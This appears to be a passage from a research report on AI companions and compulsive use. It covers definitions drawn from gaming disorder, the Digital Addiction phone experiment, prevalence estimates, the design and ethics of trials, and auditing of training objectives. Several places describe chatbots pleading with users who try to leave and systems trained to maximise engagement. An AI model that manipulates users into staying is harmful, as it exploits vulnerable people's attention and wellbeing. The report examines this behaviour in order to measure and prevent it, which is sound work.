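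The best evidence for the broader claim comes from surveys of people who use Replika, one of the older companion apps. They reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close friend, and only family members ranked higher. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked it below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. However, people who found Replika dull had probably stopped using it, so the surveys mostly include people it suits.

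However, lonely people may become attached to a companion because they lack human company, rather than because the companion is better than good company. Direct comparisons mostly support this objection. In one experiment that De Freitas describes, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion did. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered previous days, so the comparison may have favored the humans. Even so, a good friend would be harder to beat than a stranger or a randomly assigned partner.

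Companions might do better at eliciting responses other than relief from loneliness. Some of the Reddit users liked being able to say anything to a chatbot because they couldn't hurt it. A companion could therefore draw more confessions than a close friend does, even if it provides less comfort. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 31 percent found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. Most of the others presumably preferred their friends, but the minority is large enough to be worth studying.

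If AI companions mainly make up for a lack of human company, lonely people should find them less compelling after making friends. The Reddit posts provide weak evidence for this, since all four people with companion-type addictions who reported on making real connections said it helped.

A companion that only stands in for company the user lacks could still be harmful. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot has fewer chances to meet people, and may become lonelier and rely on the chatbot more. This could happen even with a mediocre chatbot, as long as it was easier to reach than a friend.

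## How compulsive use differs from heavy use, and how it is measured

Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may be unable to stop, or may enjoy it. The "digital heroin" argument is about people who cannot stop, so testing it requires a definition of compulsive use that doesn't rely on hours of use.

### A definition based on gaming disorder

The closest official model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization included in ICD-11, the current edition of its classification of diseases. It has three main features:

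1. The person has impaired control over gaming, such as when they start, how long they play and when they stop.
2. Gaming increasingly takes priority over other interests and daily activities.
3. The person keeps playing, or plays more, despite negative consequences.

CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, gives the other requirements. The pattern must cause marked distress or significant impairment in an important area of life, such as family, education or work. It normally has to last at least 12 months, but a clinician can diagnose the disorder sooner if symptoms are severe and all other requirements are met. The criteria set no minimum number of hours.

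Applied to an AI product, the same approach gives three conditions for compulsive use:

1. When the person is away from the product and thinking calmly, they want to stop or use it less.
2. They have repeatedly tried and failed, or they keep exceeding limits that they set themselves.
3. The use causes harm, such as lost sleep, missed work or marked distress.

Unlike ICD-11, this definition requires a wish to cut down. A teenager who has stopped going to school and sees nothing wrong with gaming all day could have gaming disorder under ICD-11 but wouldn't meet the first condition here. The definition therefore excludes people who deny having a problem, but it also prevents researchers from calling someone compulsive just because they disapprove of how that person spends their time.

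The definition also leaves out the loss of other interests. In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, an international panel judged the ICD-11 guidelines highly valid except for that criterion. Someone who gives up chess for a hobby they enjoy more has lost an interest but may not have a problem.

Several other kinds of use look like compulsive use from the outside. The best way to tell them apart is often to look at what happens when the person decides to cut down.

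| Kind of use | What defines it | What happens when the person decides to cut down |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | It takes many hours | They use it less, though they may miss it |
| Habit | It starts automatically in a familiar situation | They succeed once something interrupts the routine |
| Dependence on a useful tool | Some task goes worse without it | They use it less, but the task suffers |
| Regretted use | They later think the time was badly spent | They may succeed, if they try at all |
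| Compulsive use | It persists despite harm and a wish to stop | They repeatedly fail and the harm continues |

Dependence, habit and compulsive use can overlap. A programmer might depend on an AI model at work, open it out of habit at lunch, and be unable to stop talking to it at night.

### Three users

A novelist might write with an AI model for ten hours a day, enjoy the work, meet her deadlines and take August off without difficulty. She is a heavy user and depends on the tool, because she would write more slowly without it, but her use isn't compulsive. It would be if she kept trying to stop work at six, kept failing, and her health or marriage suffered. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, pointing out that psychiatry doesn't recognize any addiction that consists only of relying on a tool. They expect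 emotional reliance on AI to be riskier than reliance on it as a tool.

A widower who talks to a companion app for three hours every evening, and is glad to have it, is a heavy user but not a compulsive one, because he doesn't want to use it less. The app may still keep him from making friends. That harm could be serious, but a time limit would take away his company without replacing it. His case is harder to judge if the app has influenced his wishes, for example by pleading with him whenever he tries to leave. It would help to ask him after two weeks without the app whether he wants it back, though he might say yes simply because he was lonely.

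A nurse uses a roleplay chatbot for only 40 minutes a day, but she starts at midnight before early shifts. She has deleted the app four times, and she makes mistakes at work when she is tired. Her use meets all three conditions, although many people spend far longer on their phones. A clinician might still judge her impairment too mild for a diagnosis, so compulsive use in this sense is broader than a diagnosable disorder.

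### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

The nurse's use could involve a habit, a failure of self-control or both. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) separated the two in an experiment with ordinary phone apps. Their main analysis covers 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited in 2020. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps combined.

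The three economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means using an app more today increases demand for it later. A self-control problem means people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a random quarter of the participants a bonus for using the six apps less. Participants earned $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks, up to $150. This works out to $2.50 for each hour avoided. If past use had no effect on demand, people should have returned to their normal use as soon as the payments stopped.

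To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60 percent of participants set their own daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Some people could get extra time after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't get any. Participants weren't paid to set limits, so someone who always used their phone as planned would have had no reason to set one that would stop them.

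During the three weeks of payments, the bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the following three weeks, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This is good evidence that past use affects later use, but it doesn't show why. People may have stopped opening the apps automatically, learned that they didn't miss them, or fallen out of touch with friends there.

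The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78 percent of people with access to limits still had ones strict enough to affect their usual use. However, about half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

### Where the 31 percent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use they studied. They didn't observe this directly. It comes from a model in which a stock of habit, s, carries over from each three-week period to the next:

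s(next period) = ρ × (s + x),

where x is current use and ρ (rho) is the share that carries over. The decline in the bonus's effect, from 56 to 19 to 12 minutes, implies a ρ of about 0.30. It also implies that each extra minute in the stock raises use by λ = 1.15 minutes.

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, which the researchers take as the direct effect of self-control problems. But the extra use builds up habit, which leads to still more use. In the long run, the total effect is

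24.3 ÷ (1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31 percent of 153. About half of the estimate therefore depends on how the model treats habit.

If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it fell slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The 16 percent reduction is therefore a safer figure than the 31 percent, though it may be too low because many people could get around their limits. Participants were also volunteers living through the first months of the pandemic. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

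The effect also varies widely around the average. The model implies that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

*Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, restates the result as evidence that digital addiction drives about one-third of social media use. This doesn't mean that a third of users are addicted. The six apps included web browsers, which people use for much besides social media, and the economists' definition of addiction doesn't require harm. The bonus improved a combined measure of wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. Neither the bonus nor the limits significantly changed happiness, anxiety or depression. Much of the excess use was probably a nuisance rather than compulsive use in the full sense.

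### Questionnaires

Most studies identify problematic use with a questionnaire. Allcott and colleagues used 16 questions, such as how often people lost sleep from using their phone late at night. Each answer scored from 0 for "never" to 1 for "always". Seven questions covered milder signs, such as using the phone to improve mood, and nine covered more serious ones, such as withdrawal and conflict with other parts of life. At the start of the study, 84 percent of people often or always had at least one milder sign, and 41 percent had at least one serious sign.

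Adding up the answers can rank people in the wrong order. Someone who always has all seven milder signs and none of the serious ones scores 7, while someone who always has three serious signs and no others scores 3, although the second person's use is more likely to be compulsive.

Some common questions are also poor at identifying problematic use. The expert panel on gaming disorder concluded that tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) and playing to escape a bad mood can't distinguish problematic from ordinary gaming. Sun and colleagues' questionnaire for generative AI has one item for each of the nine criteria that DSM-5 proposes for internet gaming disorder. These include tolerance and escape, so the questionnaire may count some enthusiastic users as problematic.

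People's answers can also change without a matching change in behaviour. Before the payments began, people who knew they would soon receive the bonus reported more addiction than the others, although they were using their phones slightly less. They may have hoped to cut down early and felt they had failed.

Asking people several times a day reduces memory errors. The psychologist José César Perales, commenting on a different study, considers such reports and automatic phone records less prone to bias than recollection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO data on adolescent social media use and gaming*, the statistician Ben Carter says the questionnaire behind the data is unvalidated but still better than screen time alone.

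### Usage logs

Logs measure the amount and timing of use much more accurately than people remember them. Every five seconds, Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open on a person's phone. It couldn't record laptop use, though, or show whether someone on YouTube was learning to fix a tap or putting off going to bed.

A log can still contain better clues than total time. The nurse's late-night sessions and repeated reinstallations would look unusual, even though her 40 minutes would not. These clues need to be checked with the person, because a late-night session may be the equivalent of an afternoon one for someone who works nights.

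### Intended use and paid limits

The gap between intended and actual use comes closer to the definition, but it depends on what people mean by "intended". When Allcott and colleagues asked people about their ideal phone use, about 42 percent thought they used their phone the right amount and 0.5 percent too little. The rest thought they used it too much, and wanted to use it 34 percent less on average. However, people can say this without cutting back, and some may give an answer that sounds responsible.

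The gap is much smaller when people are asked to predict their use. People with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, even though the researchers told them their recent average and paid for accurate predictions. But this gap measures whether people know how they will behave. The nurse could correctly predict that she will be awake at one in the morning and still be unable to change it. It would be better to compare her actual use with a limit she sets in the afternoon.

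Researchers can also measure how much people would pay to limit their own use, which makes their wish to cut down more credible. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks with the limits. About 58 percent would give up something, and 20 percent more than $10.

This measure can miss serious cases. People have no reason to pay for a limit if they wrongly believe they can stop without help, or if they expect to get around it. The measure can also produce false positives, because people may accept an unfamiliar tool to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues consider this unlikely in their study, since most people kept the limits for 12 weeks.

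### Effort, cues and rewards that lose their value

Researchers who study drugs in animals often use a test in which each reward takes more effort to get than the last, and they record the point at which the animal gives up. An app could run the same kind of test by making people wait 5 seconds for the first clip and doubling the wait for each clip after that, so the wait for the eighth would be more than ten minutes.

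This measures wanting without relying on what people say, but people can also have good reasons to make an effort. The novelist would probably wait ten minutes for her AI model on the day before a deadline. People may also wait because they have nothing else to do in the laboratory, so the test should include an alternative, such as a magazine or a different app.

Cue tests measure reactions to a signal such as a notification sound. Researchers might record cravings, skin conductance or how quickly someone reaches for the phone. A strong reaction shows that the signal matters to the person, but not that they can't resist it. A parent may react just as quickly to a message from their child's school.

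The last test is whether someone keeps seeking a reward after it has lost its value. Researchers can let a rat eat as much of a food as it wants, then see whether it keeps pressing the lever that used to deliver that food. They give no food during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the lever. A rat that keeps pressing is probably acting from habit.

Researchers could run a similar test on an app by having people watch clips until they were bored, then recording whether they opened the app again while using their phones for something else. It is hard to make an app worthless, though, because the next clip might be better or a friend might have sent a message. The test is also better at detecting habit than compulsion. Someone who opens an app without thinking may close it two seconds later, while the nurse might stop whenever she was bored but be unable to resist opening it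 the next night.

The table shows what several of these measures would probably find for the three users.

| Measure | Novelist | Widower | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Very high | High | Low |
| Questions about escape | Low or moderate | High | Moderate or high |
| Use beyond a limit they would set | Little or none | Little or none | Large |
| Payment for a limit | None | None | Some, if she expects it to work |
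| Effort to get access | High on working days | High in the evening | High at midnight |

Only the measures that involve a person's own limits single out the nurse. These measures don't show harm, so a researcher would still need to check something like her sleep or work.

### How common is problematic use?

The November 2026 estimate that over 10 percent of the world's population has problematic internet use came from a commission of experts convened by *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Perales, in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet…* (2026), explains that the report sets out the commission's position and isn't an empirical study. dpa-AFX's *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen digitale Suchtfallen* (2026) also attributes the figure to an expert estimate, though Wilkins describes it as the result of a study.

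The category is very broad. The Irish Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026) lists online shopping, pornography and "cyberchondria" (searching for health information so much that it increases anxiety). Perales also criticizes the commission for leaving out sceptical researchers and reviewing the evidence selectively. These objections are good reasons not to treat the 10 percent figure as a measurement of addiction, though they don't show that it is too high.

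*Global Burden Of Problematic Internet Use* pooled 753 studies of about 3 million people:

| Type of problematic use | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Gaming | 6% |
| Internet use in general | 16% |
| Social media | 23% |
| Smartphones | 32% |

The figures are hard to reconcile if they all describe the same level of severity, because social media is part of the internet and problems with it shouldn't be more common than problems with the internet as a whole. Different questionnaires, cut-offs and samples are a likely explanation. More than 99 percent of the variation between studies came from these differences or from real differences between populations, rather than from chance. Nine of the ten systematic reviews that supplied the data were rated low or critically low in quality.

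A fairly accurate questionnaire can greatly overestimate how common a rare problem is. Suppose 2 percent of people use an app compulsively, and a questionnaire correctly flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 8 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9.6 percent of people, and about four-fifths of those flagged would not be compulsive users.

Based on surveys in China and the United States, Sun and colleagues estimate that problematic use of generative AI affects 5 to 10 percent of people. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Both figures could be accurate, because the first comes from people's answers about many kinds of problem and the second from signs of a single problem on one service. Neither is an estimate of how many people meet all three conditions for compulsive use.

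### Is it an addiction?

Experts disagree even about gaming, which has been studied for much longer than generative AI. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* says a group of scholars objected in 2016 that it was too early to add gaming disorder to ICD-11. They thought the research was poor, the symptoms were not agreed on, and the description was too similar to those of gambling and drug disorders. The University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* says only about half of experts support including it.

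Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5 lists social media addiction. An expert quoted by SMC España says that clinicians therefore can't diagnose it, and find it difficult to separate excessive use from addictive use.

Sun and colleagues cite Kooli and colleagues, who called in 2025 for criteria for an addiction to generative AI. They also cite Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, who warned that hasty labels could make ordinary behaviour look like an illness and trivialize serious addictions. At least four questionnaires are meant to measure addiction to generative AI. Sun and colleagues object that most of these are based on the assumption that such an addiction exists, and they use the term "problematic use" in their own questionnaire.

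*Brainrot*, which does use the word "addiction", reports that a keyword search of papers at leading AI conferences found only two on the subject. This shortage of studies is a good argument for more research, but also a reason to be careful about naming a disorder.

Perales makes the strongest case against a broad label. He compares "problematic use of the internet" to "problematic use of the urban environment", because people do many different things in both. Someone can have a gambling disorder online or in a casino, so a general category may obscure the specific problem. The same objection applies to "AI addiction", which could cover roleplay, companionship and an inability to stop asking questions. The objection is weaker against the commission's proposals on infinite scroll and autoplay, since those features could cause similar problems in very different apps.

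Researchers can measure the problem before they agree on a name for it, by reporting how many people want to use a particular product less, repeatedly fail to do so and suffer harm as a result. The name may matter sooner for patients. A doctor can treat the nurse's lack of sleep without diagnosing an AI addiction, but an insurer that pays only for recognized disorders might not cover help with the chatbot use.

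## What an experiment on people would have to show

The nurse who keeps reinstalling a roleplay chatbot meets the definition of compulsive use, but her case doesn't show whether the chatbot's design caused it. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different kinds of content and follow them for months.

### Four versions of one app

Suppose the product is an app for fifteen-second videos. Each participant gets one of four versions, which look identical apart from the clips:

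| Group | What the app shows |
|---|---|
| Selected | The best existing clips that a recommender can find for that person |
| Untrained | Clips generated from the person's stated interests, by a model with no engagement training |
| Tailored | Clips from the same model after training on that person's viewing |
| Swapped | Clips that the app made for someone else in the tailored group |

Comparing the tailored group with the selected group tests whether generating clips for each user produces stronger responses than selecting them. The recommender needs a large pool and several weeks of each person's viewing history, since tailored clips could easily outperform a weak feed. If the selected clips include each person's own favourites, the first few days also test whether a generator can produce stronger stimuli than those in the natural reference set. A stronger first response to the tailored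 clips than to the favourites would support both the premise that responses keep rising and the premise that a generator can find stimuli that raise them. If the responses were equal, the experiment wouldn't show which premise had failed.

The tailored and untrained groups use the same generator, so a difference between them comes from engagement training. If the researchers train only on viewing time, and more people in the tailored group break their own limits and suffer as a result, that would be good evidence that such training raises compulsive use without anyone intending it.

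The swapped group, which psychologists call a yoked control, shows whether the clips have to fit the viewer. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of an educational game, explains that both partners receive the same material, so a difference in outcome comes from adapting it to one of them. However, the material may suit the other partner by coincidence. If both are keen anglers, swapping their clips would change little.

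The opposite problem is probably more serious here. A clip made for an angler may bore a dancer, so the tailored group could easily score higher than the swapped group even if the angler would have enjoyed a clip made for the average viewer just as much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), an experiment on charity appeals, addressed this by comparing texts personalized for the reader, texts personalized for a different kind of reader, and generic texts. Here, a fifth group could provide the generic comparison by watching clips from a generator trained on everybody's engagement. A simpler option is to pair people with the same broad interests, so that swapping removes only the finer tailoring.

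For a chatbot, researchers would have to swap the trained settings between participants instead of swapping the replies, because a reply to somebody else's message would make no sense.

Tailoring clips to one person also takes data. Someone who watches for 30 minutes a day reacts to 120 clips, or 3,360 in four weeks, about a third of the number of showings needed in the search with a monkey's neuron. The generator would therefore have to start from a model trained on data from many other people. Even if it failed to beat the feed, a better generator might succeed later.

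### What has to stay the same

Speed alone can change behaviour, as it did in the slowed-down roulette game. The delay before the next clip should therefore be the same for every group, even if one group's clips are ready sooner. Clip length, autoplay and notifications should match too.

The reward schedule is harder to equalize. The app could rank the clips it has prepared for each person and put the most promising fifth at the same randomly chosen positions in every group. The best clips would then arrive at the same points in each group but could still differ in strength, which is what the trial compares. Without such a rule, the researchers might attribute an effect of timing to the pictures. Swapping clips doesn't solve this problem. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, a paper on animal learning, accepts yoking as a control for intermittent and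 delayed rewards, but not for the extra variability that appears when a response stops being rewarded.

Generated clips could have an advantage because people have seen fewer of them and they feel novel. If everyone first watched a mixture of human-made and generated clips for two weeks, the novelty would partly wear off and the researchers would have a baseline. After that, no group should see repeats, and sessions should all cover the same number of topics. The app shouldn't label the generated clips, provided that participants agree to this beforehand and learn the details at the end.

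The experiment also has to prevent the software from learning across groups. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave some users more videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 percent that week, and their overall use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had been showing some of these people too little celebrity content. It learned from the campaign that they liked it and kept supplying more.

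In a trial of compulsive use, that persistence would look a lot like sensitization, even if only the feed had changed. Researchers should train each group's system separately. At the end, they should move everyone to one fixed feed that was not trained on data from the trial, and see whether the differences between groups remain.

### Reading the results

To compare how people change, researchers need to give every group the same exposure. *Attentional bias modification in depression through gaze contingencies and regulatory control*, a plan for a depression trial, matches exposure by showing the control group its pictures for as long as the treated group looks at them. But the time people choose to spend is also an outcome. A simple compromise is to have everyone watch for exactly 20 minutes on weekdays and as much as they like at weekends. Researchers would measure wanting and liking separately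 each week, and compare use with limits people set in advance.

| Result in the tailored group, compared with the selected group | Most likely explanation | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting and liking rise together | A better product | People stay within their own limits |
| Wanting rises while liking stays flat or falls | Sensitization | A notification still triggers a strong urge after a month without the app |
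| A large first response fades | Novelty | A new style of clip briefly restores it |
| A large first response lasts, but wanting doesn't grow | A supernormal stimulus | The clips beat each person's favourites |
| Use rises, but wanting doesn't | Habit | A short delay before the app opens reduces use |
| More people repeatedly break their limits and suffer harm | Compulsive use | Interviews and sleep records agree |

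More than one row can apply, since a better product can also be harmful. Someone might enjoy the clips more each week and still lose sleep over them.

Researchers also have to decide in advance how large a change must be to count. In the month-long trial of friendly and cold chatbots, Kirk and colleagues based their main classification only on whether each person's liking and wanting went up or down. The largest group, 45 percent, showed a rise in both. But if the ratings had varied only at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four categories, including the one that signals dependency. Requiring a change of, say, 10 points out of 100 would remove many of these false signals.

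### How many people

The size of a trial depends on the smallest effect it should detect. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance, called power, of finding one that does. For a difference between two averages, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For d = 0.1, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, n is about 1,570.

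For a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

A rise in compulsive use from 3 to 4 percent needs about 5,300 people per group.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| 0.03 standard deviations | 17,400 |
| Compulsive use of 4% instead of 3% | 5,300 |
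| The same, measured with an imperfect questionnaire | 22,600 |
| Compulsive use of 3.3% instead of 3% | 53,200 |

Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each level of friendliness, so a comparison between two levels could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. Pooling the levels, as they did for their main comparisons, makes smaller effects detectable, but even smaller ones are quite plausible. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that changing how social media feeds rank posts shifted people's attitudes by 0.03 standard deviations, with no significant change in wellbeing.

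The imperfect questionnaire from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 8 percent of ordinary users, turns true rates of 3 and 4 percent into measured rates of 10.5 and 11.3 percent. The difference shrinks slightly and the noise nearly triples, so the trial has to be four times as large. Checking people's answers against their self-set limits and sleep might cost less than recruiting the extra participants.

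Four groups of 5,300 make 21,200 people, or about 23,600 if a tenth drop out. Correcting for the three main comparisons would raise each group to about 7,100. A university could perhaps run a study of this size with a large grant, but only a platform could look for a rise in compulsive use from 3 to 3.3 percent. In an app with 100 million users, that rise would mean 300,000 more compulsive users.

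### Harm in a small group

Suppose that 10 percent of people are vulnerable, and that tailored clips raise their rate of compulsive use from 12 to 22 percent. The rate for everyone else stays at 2 percent. The overall rate then rises from 3 to 4 percent, and a trial of the general public would need 5,300 people per group to detect the increase. A trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need about 220 per group.

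Researchers would have to specify beforehand which people they expect to be vulnerable, such as those with past gambling problems or severe loneliness. If they tested 20 subgroups afterwards, they would expect about one significant difference by chance alone.

The loss of users can also hide harm. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically how a change can look good in a short test but drive people away in the long run. Suppose half of an app's users are casual and half are loyal. A change raises the share of casual users who return each month from 50 to 56 percent, but lowers the share of loyal users who return from 95 to 92 percent. After one month, 74 percent of all users remain instead of 72.5 percent, so the test looks like a success. After a year, 18 percent remain instead of 27 percent.

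In a trial of compulsive use, the people who drop out may be the ones who felt trapped and deleted the app. If researchers analysed only those who stayed, the tailored clips would look safer than they were. Researchers should therefore keep contacting everyone they assigned to a group, including people who have stopped watching.

### How long exposure must last

In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) drew on the experience of experts from 15 online platforms and found that companies typically test changes for three days to three months. That is often long enough for ordinary business decisions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

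Two weeks would probably be too short for this trial. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, 29 percent of it appears within two weeks and 88 percent within three months. Detecting an eventual difference of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 18,300 people per group after two weeks, but only 2,050 after three months. Wanting may grow faster or slower, since nobody has measured its timing for generated video.

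Effects also occasionally reverse over time. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, the time they spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. At Pinterest, adding notification badges raised daily use by 7 percent early on and by 2.5 percent later, which looks like a novelty effect combined with a smaller lasting one. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

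Some platforms have run very long experiments, called holdouts, in which a random group of users doesn't get a feature that everyone else has. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a Twitter holdout that began in 2016 and kept some users on a mostly chronological feed. A later analysis found that these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Facebook gave a group of its users weaker filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, this group was slightly more active than other users, but after two years it was less active.

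These experiments show that a platform can keep randomly assigned groups separate for years. They also suggest that content that strongly attracts people at first can eventually put them off. But they recorded activity and not failed attempts to stop, and none of them compared generated content with a feed. Cunningham and colleagues note that ranking changes rarely affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect the effect.

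A reasonable minimum would be three months of exposure and another month without the app. That is much shorter than the 12 months a diagnosis of gaming disorder normally requires, so the trial could detect early signs of compulsive use but would show little about how long it lasts.

### Testing for harm without causing it

A trial could prove that tailored clips cause compulsive use only by causing it in some participants. Drug researchers face the same problem. Under NIDA's *NACDA Guidelines for Administration of Drugs to Human Subjects*, written for American research on addictive drugs, researchers should give participants the smallest amount needed to answer the research question. They should very rarely give such drugs to people who have never used any, and generally shouldn't give them to people in treatment. A monitoring board reviews the data during the study, and its findings can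 justify changing or ending the study.

A video trial could copy most of this. It would exclude people with a current gambling or internet problem, serious depression or insomnia. It would probably exclude children too, although the "digital heroin" paper describes adolescents as being at particular risk. These exclusions could prevent the trial from detecting harm. In the example with 10 percent vulnerable people, excluding them leaves 2 percent compulsive use in every group, so adding participants would not reveal the harm.

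Short exposures are safer, but they answer a different question. The FDA, the American drug regulator, recommends that companies test whether a drug is likely to be abused by giving each treatment once to experienced recreational users who aren't dependent. The main measure is how much they like the drug, and a secondary one is whether they would take it again. A similar test of tailored clips could show whether their immediate pull exceeds that of a good feed. It couldn't show sensitization, which takes repeated exposure. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters: a single conversation with a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas four weeks of conversations did. (They didn't assign people randomly between one conversation and four weeks, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

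The riskiest drug tests use animals. The FDA's guidance describes giving them a drug for at least four weeks, stopping it, and watching for withdrawal. A video made to suit one person's tastes has no equivalent animal test.

Two other parts of the guidance would transfer well to video. A drug study must include a drug that people are known to abuse, and participants must respond to it more strongly than to a placebo. Otherwise, a finding of no effect might only mean that the test was insensitive. In a video trial, researchers could include an activity that heavy users already struggle to stop. The FDA also presumes that a new drug is as likely to be abused as the comparison drug, and the company has to produce evidence against this. For video, a company would have to rule out a harmful increase in compulsive use instead of merely failing to find one. If the true rate of compulsive use were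 3 percent in both groups, ruling out an increase of one percentage point at the FDA's one-sided 5 percent level would take about 3,600 people per group.

Stopping rules would protect participants individually and as a whole. The app could switch a person to ordinary clips if they exceeded their own limit by an hour on three nights in a week, and the monitoring board could end the trial if this happened much more often in one group. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about 5 to 10 minutes of conversation a day. But someone who badly wants to keep watching may not press such a button, so an automatic rule would be safer.

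Stopping people early also prevents some of them from ever meeting the definition of compulsive use, so researchers should count each automatic switch as a separate outcome. The board also needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5 percent, because checking the results five times at that level would produce a false alarm about 14 percent of the time.

Once a product is on the market, its company could turn off engagement training for a random group of existing users and see whether fewer of them break their limits. This exposes nobody to anything new, so the test can include vulnerable people. However, sensitization may last for months after exposure ends, so if compulsive use stayed the same, the training might be harmless or might already have done lasting harm.

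Withholding the feature from a random share of new users avoids that ambiguity, and it exposes fewer people than a full launch would. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends requiring platforms to run such holdouts continuously for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and submit to independent audits. It also recommends that they measure harm to at-risk groups. Companies rarely do this voluntarily because of the expense. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes the only two long experiments on single features that WeChat Search ran during the period it covers. Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues give them practical advice on running field experiments, but warn that experimenting on these platforms is getting harder.

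## What can be learned from the system itself

Trials on people take months and usually need a platform's cooperation. An examiner can learn some things sooner by reading about how a company trained its product, or by talking to the product and recording what it does. They might find an objective that rewards engagement, behaviour that prolongs use, or an effect on users, and any of these can occur without the other two.

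### Objective, behaviour and effect

Suppose a company trains a recipe chatbot to maximize return visits. People return to a source of recipes when the food was good, so training may just teach the chatbot to give better recipes. Users would then cook dinner and close the app, and the chatbot would never ask them to stay, even though its training objective rewards engagement.

A chatbot can also plead with people who say goodbye even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. It may have learned this from romance novels in its training data, or a hobbyist may have given it a possessive character. If users find the pleading ridiculous and leave anyway, it has no effect.

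Finally, a person prone to maladaptive daydreaming might spend every night with a story-writing chatbot that a university trained only to write good prose, unable to stop asking for another chapter even though the chatbot never suggests one. Similarly, the Parkinson's patients who shopped compulsively did so in ordinary shops.

| What the examiner looks for | Where the evidence is | What it leaves open |
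|---|---|---|
| Objective | Training code, labels and launch reports | Whether the training worked, and by what means |
| Behaviour | Test conversations and chat logs | Why the system does it, and whether it works on people |
| Effect | Trials, interviews and usage records | Which part of the product is responsible, unless the trial varied that part |

### Inspecting the training

An auditor can start with the reward function, the formula that scores outputs during training. Kuaishou's, for example, always gives a higher reward for more clicks or purchases. But the auditor also has to check what each term measures. A term called "quality" could be a prediction of whether the user will send two more messages, which is how Chai defined a good reply in one of its reward models.

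A company can also select for engagement after training. Suppose it trains ten versions of a chatbot with no engagement term in the reward function, tests them on users and releases the one that people use longest. If the versions' effects on time spent have a standard deviation of 1 percent, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 percent above the mean. Twelve such releases in a year would raise time spent by about 20 percent, if the tests are accurate and the gains last. An auditor would see nothing suspicious in the reward function, so they also need the launch reports, including those for rejected versions.

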